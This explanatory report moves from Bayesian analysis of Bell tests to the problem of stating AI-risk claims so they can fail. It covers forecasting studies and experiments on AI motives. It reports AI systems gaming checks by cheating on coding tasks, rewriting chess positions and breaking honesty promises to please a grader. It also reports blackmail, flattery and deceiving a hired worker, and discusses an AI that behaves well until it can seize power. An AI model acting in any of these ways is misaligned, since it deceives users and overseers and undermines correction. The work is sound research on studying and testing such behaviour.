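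Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, replies that science relies on philosophical premises too. Her main example is special relativity, in which distant events are not simultaneous in any absolute sense. A rival "neo-Lorentzian" theory makes the same predictions, but in it one observer's judgements of simultaneity are the correct ones. Since no experiment can distinguish the two theories, physicists who prefer special relativity do so because it is simpler. The principle that we should prefer simpler theories is philosophical, and here it outweighs common sense. If one philosophical premise can outweigh common sense, Rinard argues, an argument made entirely of such premises could too.

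She argues that the first scientist in history would have been justified in using the principle without any record of success, against the reply that we trust it only because science has such a good record. She also gives an example in which first impressions mislead and no observation is involved. Mathematicians accept that two sets are the same size whenever their members pair off exactly. The positive integers pair off with the even ones (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on), so mathematicians gave up the claim that there are more positive integers than even ones, even though it had seemed the more obvious of the two.

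Rinard is right that science needs philosophical premises. But an argument can fail even when each of its premises is more credible than the belief it attacks, because doubts about the premises add up. Suppose two premises, A and B, together rule out a common-sense belief C, and someone gives A and B a credence (a degree of belief) of 70% each and C a credence of 60%. These figures are consistent if exactly one of the three is false, with a 30% chance that it is A, 30% that it is B and 40% that it is C. If she had to choose between C and either premise, she should keep the premise, but C is still more likely to be true than false.

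### What a believer in 1964 should have concluded

The arithmetic is less kind to locality once Bell's theorem comes in. Imagine a physicist who gives local realism a credence of 90%, and who is 99% sure that the quantum predictions hold at the angles nobody has tried. She has never seen any connection between the two. Bell's theorem then convinces her that they cannot both be true (leaving aside the side assumptions). Three possibilities remain:

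- Local realism is true and the predictions fail: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- Local realism is false and the predictions hold: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099.
- Both are wrong: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The first possibility makes up 0.009 of a total of 0.109, so her credence in local realism drops from 90% to about 8% before anyone has run an experiment. If she had given the quantum predictions only a 50% chance of being right, it would have dropped to 82%.

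For physicists who were already very confident in quantum mechanics, the theorem and the theory's earlier success were enough reason to give up local realism. Shimony, with his odds of a million to one, was one of them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Very strong evidence in favor of quantum mechanics*, think everyone should have been very confident in the theory. They argue that by the mid-1960s no observation contradicted it and none supported local hidden variables, so an honest starting credence already strongly favoured quantum mechanics.

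But the earlier successes of quantum mechanics could not be evidence against the kind of theory that had worried Holt, which differs from quantum mechanics only at the untested angles. The objection to such a theory was that it seems contrived, which is a judgement about simplicity of the kind Rinard describes. It is a good judgement, but Clauser was not foolish to give it less weight than Shimony did.

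After the experiments, physicists no longer had to decide how much weight to give quantum mechanics when judging local realism. As Shalm and colleagues point out, Bell's theorem does not prove that quantum mechanics is valid. The limit on S comes from local realism and the side assumptions alone, so even a physicist who completely distrusted quantum mechanics could see that the data exceeded that limit.

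### Putting numbers on Delft and Vienna

A believer in local realism can use Bayes's rule to work out how much the data should change her confidence in it. To get her odds on local realism after an experiment, she divides her earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the rival theory divided by their probability under local realism.

Hensen and colleagues recorded 196 wins in 245 rounds of the CHSH game. If a theory wins each round with probability p, the probability of any particular sequence with 196 wins and 49 losses is p¹⁹⁶(1 − p)⁴⁹. The best that a local theory can do is p = 0.75, and the value that fits the data best is p = 0.8. The likelihood ratio is therefore

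(0.8/0.75)¹⁹⁶ × (0.2/0.25)⁴⁹ ≈ 5.6.

Someone who starts out 90% confident in local realism has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by 5.6 leaves 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. The Delft result should make her less confident, but she may still reasonably think that local realism is more likely true than not. Anyone who mistook the published P value of 0.039 for the probability of local realism would put it at about 4%.

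The ratio of 5.6 is also an upper limit, because it uses a win rate chosen to fit the data. With the group's own prediction of S = 2.30, the ratio is just under 5, and the believer's confidence ends at about 65%. A perfect quantum experiment's win rate of 85.4% fits the data worse than the best local theory does, with a ratio of 0.43. The data therefore favour quantum mechanics only when it is combined with a realistic account of the equipment's flaws.

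However, few local theories would predict a win rate of exactly 75% with flawed equipment. Suppose the flaws that lowered the quantum prediction from 2.83 to 2.30 had weakened the correlations of Bell's arrow model by the same proportion. The model would then predict a win rate of about 70%, and the likelihood ratio against it would be about 330. A physicist who had put her 90% on that model, and the rest on quantum mechanics, would end up with less than 3% on the model.

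Gu and colleagues applied Bayesian methods to the Delft, Munich, Boulder and Vienna data. They started by treating quantum mechanics and local theories as equally likely, although they thought this was too generous to local theories. They found strong evidence for quantum mechanics in each experiment, including Delft. That is stronger evidence than a ratio of 5.6 suggests, partly because they averaged over many local theories instead of picking the best one. In simulations with as few trials as Delft's, they more often found evidence for the wrong kind of theory.

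They also compared the best quantum fit directly with the best local fit for Boulder and Vienna. The table also includes the Delft calculation, and each calculation starts from a credence of 0.9.

| Test | Likelihood ratio | Credence in local realism afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 5.6 | 0.62 |
| Boulder | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Vienna | 1.5 × 10⁶⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |

The quantum fit in the last two rows depends on how often a laser pulse produces a pair of photons. The Vienna paper gives a rate of 0.0035 per pulse, but with that rate the data would favour the best local theory by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁴¹. Gu and colleagues therefore estimated the rate from the data and got 0.00287.

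Adjusting the rate after seeing the data seems justified here, though such adjustments are usually suspect. The three Vienna runs they analysed required three different rates, which they attribute to changes in the strength of the laser. With the same kind of correction, quantum mechanics fits the Boulder data almost as well as any theory without faster-than-light signals could. The published P values do not depend on the rate, because the limit for local theories holds whatever the rate is. Refuting local realism therefore requires less knowledge of the equipment than supporting quantum mechanics does.

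### The assumption that more data cannot strengthen

Nobody should believe a number like 6 × 10⁻⁶⁵, because it assumes that the settings were independent of λ, and no amount of Bell test data can confirm that. Suppose the believer is 99% sure of this assumption, and a superdeterministic theory would have predicted the results as well as quantum mechanics did. By the same arithmetic as for 1964, her credence in local realism cannot fall below about 8%, however many rounds anyone runs. If she is 99.9% sure, the minimum is about 0.9%.

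Rinard's description fits this case well. The argument against local realism needs a premise that the experiment cannot check, and physicists who reject superdeterminism do so largely because it seems so complicated. The Bell tests even weaken her own example a little. The extra fact about simultaneity in the neo-Lorentzian view looked useless in 1905, but the usual form of Bohm's theory uses it.

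Local realism was, however, overturned in the way Kelly rightly says common-sense beliefs can be. Quantum mechanics predicted a correlation that a local realist should have thought impossible, and people who had hoped for the opposite result measured it. Measurement independence was available in 1935, and Einstein relied on something like it when he let an experimenter choose what to measure on particle 1. But it did not discredit locality until Bell combined it with numerical predictions, without which his premises are consistent with one another.

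Kelly also points out that we do not call a scientific method bad for leading people astray when their evidence happens to be misleading. Einstein's evidence was misleading because every phenomenon he knew was compatible with locality, and nobody had examined the ones that were not.

### Was locality ever common sense?

A critic could say that locality is not common sense, since physicists had to learn it and plenty of people have believed in curses and horoscopes. The objection has considerable merit, because the claim that no act anywhere ever has an immediate distant effect is much bolder than the ordinary belief that painting a ball in Vienna does nothing to a ball in Sydney.

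The experiments overturned only the generalisation. Painting a ball in Vienna still does nothing noticeable in Sydney, because nobody can use entanglement to send a signal. Kelly distinguishes beliefs that vary with time and place from a "Hard Core" of beliefs that do not, such as the belief that many people have lived on the surface of the Earth. Most interpretations of the Bell tests are consistent with these core beliefs, and the experimenters relied on them whenever they trusted that their detectors were where they had put them.

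Rinard answers a similar objection about relativity. She thinks that when we say two people are brushing their teeth at the same time, we mean it absolutely, so relativity contradicts even that everyday claim. She adds that evidence could overturn the hard core too. If someone agreed to donate her hands to medicine and was told she would wake with perfect replicas, then after the operation she should stop believing that she has real hands. That seems right, but the evidence from Bell tests gives nobody a reason to doubt that Moore's pencil exists.

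### One case among many

Another fair objection is that local realism makes a good story because the intuition turned out to be wrong. We would learn little from a collection of such stories about how often strong convictions are wrong. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration in Italy announced that neutrinos from CERN seemed to have arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists thought an unknown fault was more credible than a particle faster than light, which is a Moorean response to a measurement. They were right, and the collaboration later found a badly connected optical cable.

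Holt similarly held on to a prior conviction when he distrusted his own data. He turned out to be right, but Einstein's conviction misled him in the same dispute, so we can't infer from these cases how often intuitions are right.

Regardless of who turned out to be right, Holt's doubt gave people something to look for, a fault in one apparatus, while Einstein's conviction gave them nothing to look for until 1964. After that, a defender of locality could say at which angles quantum mechanics should fail, and by at least how much. Anyone who still defended locality after 2015 had to blame an assumption shared by the experiments in Delft, Vienna and Boulder.

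### What the intuition was good for

Aaronson notes that partisans have scored the debate between Einstein and Bohr anywhere from full marks for Bohr to full marks for Einstein. He gives both men very high marks. If he could send a message back to Brussels in 1927, he would say that quantum mechanics still seems to be a final answer, contrary to Einstein's hope, but that there was much more to say about it than Bohr allowed.

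Einstein was a better guide than Bohr to what physicists should investigate. A physicist who thought, as Einstein did, that the distant particle must already have its properties could ask what those properties would have to be like. On Bohr's view, nothing about the separated particles needed explaining, so a physicist who accepted it had no reason to work out what they would do at 45°. Cavalcanti calls a return to Einstein's dream of a local and realist theory "a hopeless goal", but he considers the problems that Einstein and Schrödinger raised as urgent as ever.

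Bell's 1964 paper cites Einstein's sentence about holding fast three times, once for what Bell calls the "vital assumption" of the proof. Bell introduced the assumption as a hypothesis that seemed "at least worth considering", rather than one to hold fast to, and then calculated its consequences.

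## Stating a claim about AI risk so that it can fail

People who disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also hold strong convictions, and some accuse their opponents of believing things that no observation could refute. Much of the argument concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. An aim here is a state of the world that the system's calculations and plans lead towards, as a chess program's lead towards checkmate, and it need not involve feelings. Developers train such a system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the people grading answers are misinformed about some question, they reward the wrong answer, and may end up with a system that says what graders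 like to hear. Misuse is a different problem, in which the system does what a malicious person asks.

### Why a good test result might mislead

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out in 2022 why this is hard to check. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog, he wished that AI safety were like car safety. Crashing test cars gives a fair idea of what happens in real crashes, and the worst outcome is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why AI might be different:

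- A system that behaves well may only have learned to hide bad behaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping while winning the Tour de France seven times.
- It may behave well while people have power over it and change once they do not, like King Lear's daughters after he gave up his throne.
- The systems available for study may be too weak to show the behaviour in question, so that studying them is like doing human medicine only on mice.
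- Systems far more capable than people would be unlike anything anyone has dealt with, as extraterrestrials would be.

The third reason is now the most dated. Karnofsky wrote that the systems of the day were not advanced enough to deceive and manipulate people in the ways researchers wanted to study, but within three years researchers had examples to debate. The other reasons still apply, but they show only that a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks, not that any AI system is dangerous. A critic may fairly ask what evidence could ever count against the worry.

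### The charge

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training by anything like present methods will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours. Once such AIs are more powerful than people, they argue, the AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

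Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that this is closer to theology than to science. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and they open the essay by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their argument is still worth reading, but their obvious interest in the answer is a reason to check it.

They ask for a theory with some support from existing systems, not for a murderous superintelligence as proof, which they agree would be unreasonable. They argue that if a theory of how AIs learn predicts nothing until the AI is superintelligent, nobody can check it in time. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had always been compatible with both.

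Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix to their book. It lists six kinds of case, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are recognisably human failings, and that they are rare.

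The answer is partly right. Nobody had said beforehand how often such failings should occur if the theory were true, so the list was easy to assemble afterwards. But whether the failings are human or alien matters less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Presumably no developer intended the cheating or the flattery, and one reader of their essay pointed out that a person with selfish aims and superhuman abilities would be dangerous too.

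Each side also has a consistency problem. If blackmail by an AI system raises Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence in their theory, then a system that had the same chance and did not blackmail anyone must lower it, at least a little. Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable but also treat millions of harmless conversations as direct evidence against it. Both claims can be true only if "untestable" describes how Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory, rather than the theory itself.

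### What defenders reply

Yudkowsky has argued that endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them. A weak chess player cannot predict the moves of the best chess program, but she can predict that it will beat her. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1/2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion.

These examples show that a forecast doesn't need a timetable. But people trust both forecasts because of long records, one of games and the other of decaying atoms. A theory that predicts an endpoint usually also predicts something on the way there. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next week.

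Another reply, from a reader of the essay, is that logical arguments are evidence too, and that if a future system's abilities imply certain risks, it is silly to object that nobody has observed them yet. Bell's theorem supports this point, since it gave physicists who trusted quantum mechanics a reason to doubt local realism before anyone ran an experiment. But Bell stated his premises exactly, and even an exact argument can mislead, as von Neumann's did. Arguments about AI motives are much less exact, so a doubtful premise in them is harder to find.

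The strongest reply is that people can test their methods safely only before an AI system becomes able to kill everyone or to resist correction, but the methods have to work after that point. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides the development of AI there. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of a town. If he behaves well while the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, you learn little about what he would do with an army.

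Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing that it had a real chance to take over. The supplement argues that an AI weak enough to fall for this is not the AI that people need to know about. To predict the stronger AI's behavior from the weaker one's, researchers need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested such a theory. The supplement compares this to relying on Newtonian mechanics, which had an enormous record of success but would have failed anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

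Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where the AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can observe and correct problems.

The Newtonian example helps them more than the supplement suggests. The relativistic correction factor, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), is 1.005 at a tenth of the speed of light, 1.15 at half of it and 2.3 at nine-tenths. Engineers who sent out faster and faster probes would have noticed the error long before it ruined a delivery. The supplement rules this out with a scenario in which aliens allow a single attempt and destroy the Earth if it fails. So the two sides disagree about whether there will be intermediate attempts whose failure people can both see and survive.

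There is some reason to doubt it. A probe works the same whether or not anyone is watching, whereas an AI that would seize power if it could do so safely has a motive to behave until it can. But an AI's judgement of its chances would presumably also improve by degrees, so some systems should try too early and get caught. If none ever did, that would be evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares could strengthen their case by saying how many such attempts they expect, and from what kind of system.

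### A worrying claim, restated

This section takes one claim, "trained AIs acquire aims their makers did not intend", through the steps that turned Einstein's conviction into an experiment. The comparison is this report's own, since neither side of this dispute uses Bell's work as a model.

As it stands, the claim can hardly fail, because it does not specify how many AIs or which aims. If it means "some AIs", one flattering chatbot confirms it. If it means "all AIs", one that does exactly as intended refutes it. A more definite version is that systems trained by present methods regularly acquire a lasting aim that earns high scores in training but differs from the aim their developers wrote down beforehand. This version has four premises:

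- The system has aims at all, so that it reaches the same kind of result by different routes when circumstances change.
- More than one aim would have earned the same scores in training.
- Nothing in the training reliably selects the intended aim.
- The aim persists in situations unlike those in training.

A test also needs a rival claim, and Barnett and colleagues offer "You do get what you train for." Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues would rather compare training to a child's upbringing, because evolution acts on behaviour only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

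But the slogan is ambiguous. A developer who wants working software might train a system by rewarding programs that pass a set of automatic checks. If the system learns to pass the checks with programs that don't work, that confirms the slogan if it refers to what the developer rewarded, but refutes it if it refers to what she wanted. The slogan is a rival to the worrying claim only if it means that the system will pursue what the developer wanted, in new situations as well as familiar ones, and that its departures from this will be scattered mistakes.

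Friendly conversation is not evidence for either claim over the other. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot until it talks in a friendly way. It will be equally friendly whether it has acquired the aim of helping people or the aim of earning good ratings. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even a million such conversations leave the odds unchanged. Physicists were in the same position at 0° and 90°, where Bell's local model and quantum mechanics predict the same correlations.

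Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims. Barnett and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. But we trust the coworker because of what we know about people in general, and nobody trained him to bring cookies, whereas developers train chatbots to be friendly. Evidence for or against a chatbot having sinister aims has to come from something other than its friendliness, though this argument does not make such aims likely.

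The equivalent of 45° is a situation in which the intended aim and the high-scoring one require different actions.

| Observation | If the system aims at the score | If it has the intended aim |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly conversation | expected | expected |
| Good programs when the checks are sound | expected | expected |
| Checks that a broken program can pass | uses the flaw | does the task or reports the flaw |
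| Direction of its failures | mostly towards a higher score | no particular direction |
| Retraining against one kind of cheating | other kinds persist | other kinds are rare anyway |

Suppose a developer plants flaws in the checks for 200 programming tasks, and designs the tasks so that a careless mistake is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. An AI system fails to do what she asked in 40 of them. If these failures are careless mistakes, about 20 should have raised the score, give or take 3. If 35 did, chance would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a million tries. The figures are invented, but the example illustrates how a test, unlike a list of incidents, could distinguish a system that is trying to raise its score from one that is making careless mistakes.

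Such a test also has loopholes. The system may recognise that it is being tested, or the instructions may have implied that cheating was welcome. Even a clear result would be far from establishing the book's conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours, however it is trained. Someone could accept that a system has a lasting aim of passing checks and still doubt that its successors will kill anybody, because that further claim needs its own premises and predictions.

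### A reassuring claim, restated

The claim that "problems will show up early enough to be fixed" is just as hard to refute until someone makes it specific. Barnett and colleagues support it with the record of cars, planes and electricity, and with OpenAI's language models. They argue that these models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

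"Early enough" has to mean before a failure from which people cannot recover. The claim then assumes that dangerous tendencies appear in systems too weak to do lasting harm, that someone recognises them, and that developers in a hurry will take the time to repair them. It also assumes that the repairs remove the tendencies and not only their visible signs, and that they still work in more capable systems. The rival claim is that some serious fault will first appear, or some repair will first stop working, in a system that people can no longer correct.

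Both claims predict that developers will fix many faults in weak systems, so the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is weak evidence for choosing between them. They differ over what happens when ability jumps. Before training a new model, a developer could publish a list of the faults it expects, how common each will be and which earlier repairs should hold. Outside testers could then check the trained model against the list. If the lists stayed accurate through several large jumps, the reassuring claim would have passed tests that it could have failed. The claim would fail a test if a serious unlisted fault appeared, or if an old fault came back in a form that was harder to detect.

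The flattering version of ChatGPT shows why the wording matters. The problem showed up in a product that people were already using. That was early enough for flattery, but it would be too late for a fault that could kill large numbers of people.

No series of such tests can reach the last step, because they all take place while people can still correct the system. Success at every earlier step would support the reassuring claim much as the evidence available in 1935 supported locality, without testing the cases where the claim might fail. The worried side has a similar weakness, because after each safe step its supporters can say that the dangerous one is still to come. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how much each safe step should reduce their worry.

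### Where the likeness to Bell stops

Bell's limit covers a whole class of theories, and nobody has a comparable theorem about AI. "Safe" and "unsafe" systems are not mathematically defined classes, and an unsafe system that is good enough at pretending could produce any behaviour that a safe one could. The planted flaws would provide evidence against a particular kind of unintended aim, as an experiment at 45° could provide evidence against Bell's arrow model. They would provide no evidence against a system having a different unintended aim and delaying action on it.

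Someone also has to choose the thresholds, such as whether cheating in 5% of tasks is enough to call an aim regular or whether it takes 30%. By contrast, the 2 in Bell's inequality follows from the premises.

Finally, the photons that Freedman and Clauser counted in 1972 were the same kind as those in Vienna in 2015, and the theory under test was about photons. The AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so any test on present systems needs the auxiliary assumption that later ones will resemble them in the relevant way. The two sides disagree about that assumption.

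### Asking both sides what would change their minds

Without a theorem to determine which observations should matter, researchers can still ask each side to say beforehand which ones would matter to them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were specialists.

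All 22 participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
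|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

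The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change people's estimates. They turned the best into forecasting questions. The one that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairings of a worried participant with a sceptic.

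The METR question, the best anyone found, would do little to reduce the disagreement between "Yael" and "Blake", the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as their typical case. Yael began at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would widen. If it did not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would narrow. The question would remove an average of 5.35% of their disagreement, roughly one percentage point, when each answer is weighted by how likely the two thought it was.

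Part of the reason is arithmetical. A consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot expect the answer to any question to persuade her. She can see at most a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate to 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%.

The groups also disagreed about which questions mattered. If experts chosen by the worried team agreed by 2030 that someone had found a solution in principle to the alignment problem (how to give AI systems the aims their makers intend), the median worried participant would lower their risk estimate to 2%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

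Sometimes participants could not agree on which way an answer should count. Some worried participants said a positive finding by METR would reassure them, because it would mean the testing worked. Another question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. The median was 17% on a version they were asked to consider for about an hour, lower than their estimate if the disasters never happened. An early disaster could be a sign of worse to come or a warning that comes in time to prevent it. This is the same disagreement as the one over the reassuring claim.

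In 1969 Clauser and Shimony also held very different expectations, but they had agreed on the limit, and either could have told from the counts who was right. The participants in 2023 had no such limit. They disagreed about how much weight to give arguments with many steps, and about their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

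### How the questions have turned out

Most of the questions run until 2030, but the condition of one has already been met. That question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. A panel at Open Philanthropy is responsible for the formal ruling on the question.

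The sceptics had given this a median chance of 20% and the worried group 10%, so the sceptics came closer. But the result does almost nothing to settle their dispute. In 2023 the median estimates of existential catastrophe if AI solved such a problem were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as their overall estimates at the end of the project. Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The participants' answers suggest it is not, although they gave those answers in about ten minutes, when such a proof still seemed remote.

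More recent forecasts suggest that the risk depends a good deal on how fast AI progresses. In May and June 2026, experts estimated for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow, with AI still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it was rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work. These figures are not comparable with those of 2023, which were for existential catastrophe, a higher bar. The forecasters again disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time.

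One possible way to settle the matter is to trust whichever side forecasts better. The institute can check this with an earlier, larger tournament from 2022, whose 169 participants included the sceptics it later recruited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

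That result seems to favor the specialists, who were also the more worried group, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which included some on climate technology and weapons. Individual participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

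## Testing claims about the motives of AI systems

The forecasters of 2023 looked for events in the world that would separate the worried from the sceptical, and found none that did it well. Other researchers experiment on AI systems directly, building situations in which systems with different motives should act differently, much as local realism and quantum mechanics predict different results at 45°.

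### The ape-language experiments

Psychologists have misled themselves before when trying to infer a hidden capacity from behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare those mistakes with current research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

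In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She might have been coining a compound noun or signing separately for two things in front of her, and one remark was not enough to tell which. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and counted the signs. Terrace had hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees, but he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. He may simply have learned that signing a lot made food arrive sooner.

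Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in much of the research on scheming. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a hired worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out machines. But a researcher had suggested hiring the worker, and had done the web browsing because GPT-4 could not. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which is hard to explain as an accident. The researchers also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, but these may just have been bad moves.

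They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model is told to finish a task no matter what and also to shut itself down. The model may waver between the two instructions, which sounds alarming. The control is to instruct a model to recommend one dessert while giving it information that another is better. That model might waver just as much, and if it did, the wavering in the original experiment would be evidence of how models handle contradictory instructions, not of a motive to survive.

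Summerfield and colleagues ask for stricter methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Terrace had only one Nim, whereas AI researchers can copy a model exactly, train the copies on different material and run each one thousands of times.

### What a result allows researchers to claim

At ETH Zurich, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, sort evidence by the kind of claim it can support:

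- Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting, according to a given way of scoring it.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety, such as misleading people, under realistic conditions and with varied wording.
- Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens. Researchers have to change the suspected cause, see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, and test other explanations.

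These kinds of evidence suit different decisions. They are not successive levels, since a study can establish a cause without showing any harm. Behavioural evidence is enough to justify watching a model more closely, and functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting its use. A developer needs causal evidence to argue that a model will stay safe in unfamiliar conditions.

A claim about a motive is a claim about a cause, and Gupta and colleagues complain that researchers often make such claims on behavioural evidence alone. They consider the objection that people delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels by calling for more evidence long after the harm was plain. They accept that people may have to act on weak evidence, but they say researchers should not describe it as strong.

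### Reward-seeking

Suppose one AI system tries to do what its developers want, and another tries to win the approval of its grader, the automatic procedure that scores its answers in training. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), a team from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two systems apart. They call the tendency to follow the grader "reward-seeking".

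The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that presented the grader's preferences as background fact. They didn't put the preferences in the model's instructions because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test. For one copy of the model, the grader rewarded one style of programming and users preferred the opposite style, and for a second copy, these preferences were reversed. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. None of the documents was meant to show an AI system adopting either style, so that the copies would have nothing to imitate.

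If R is the share of programs written in style f, the basic measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

It is +1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the users, and 0 for one that ignores both.

The measure includes a second party because an earlier version, which used documents about only one, failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that European Union law supposedly required, and wrote in its reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. A model might likewise adopt the grader's favourite style because it assumes users share the preference. Documents saying that users want the opposite rule out that explanation.

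Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. This check is useful but incomplete, because the motives of a model trained on purpose to please somebody may be easier to detect than those of a model that picked up the habit by accident, much as the light used to calibrate a detector may differ from entangled photons.

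They then tested early and late versions of o3 from a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, but it can finish its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree, with one preferring honesty and the other a finished task.

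| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with a grader that rewarded honesty, one that rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version.

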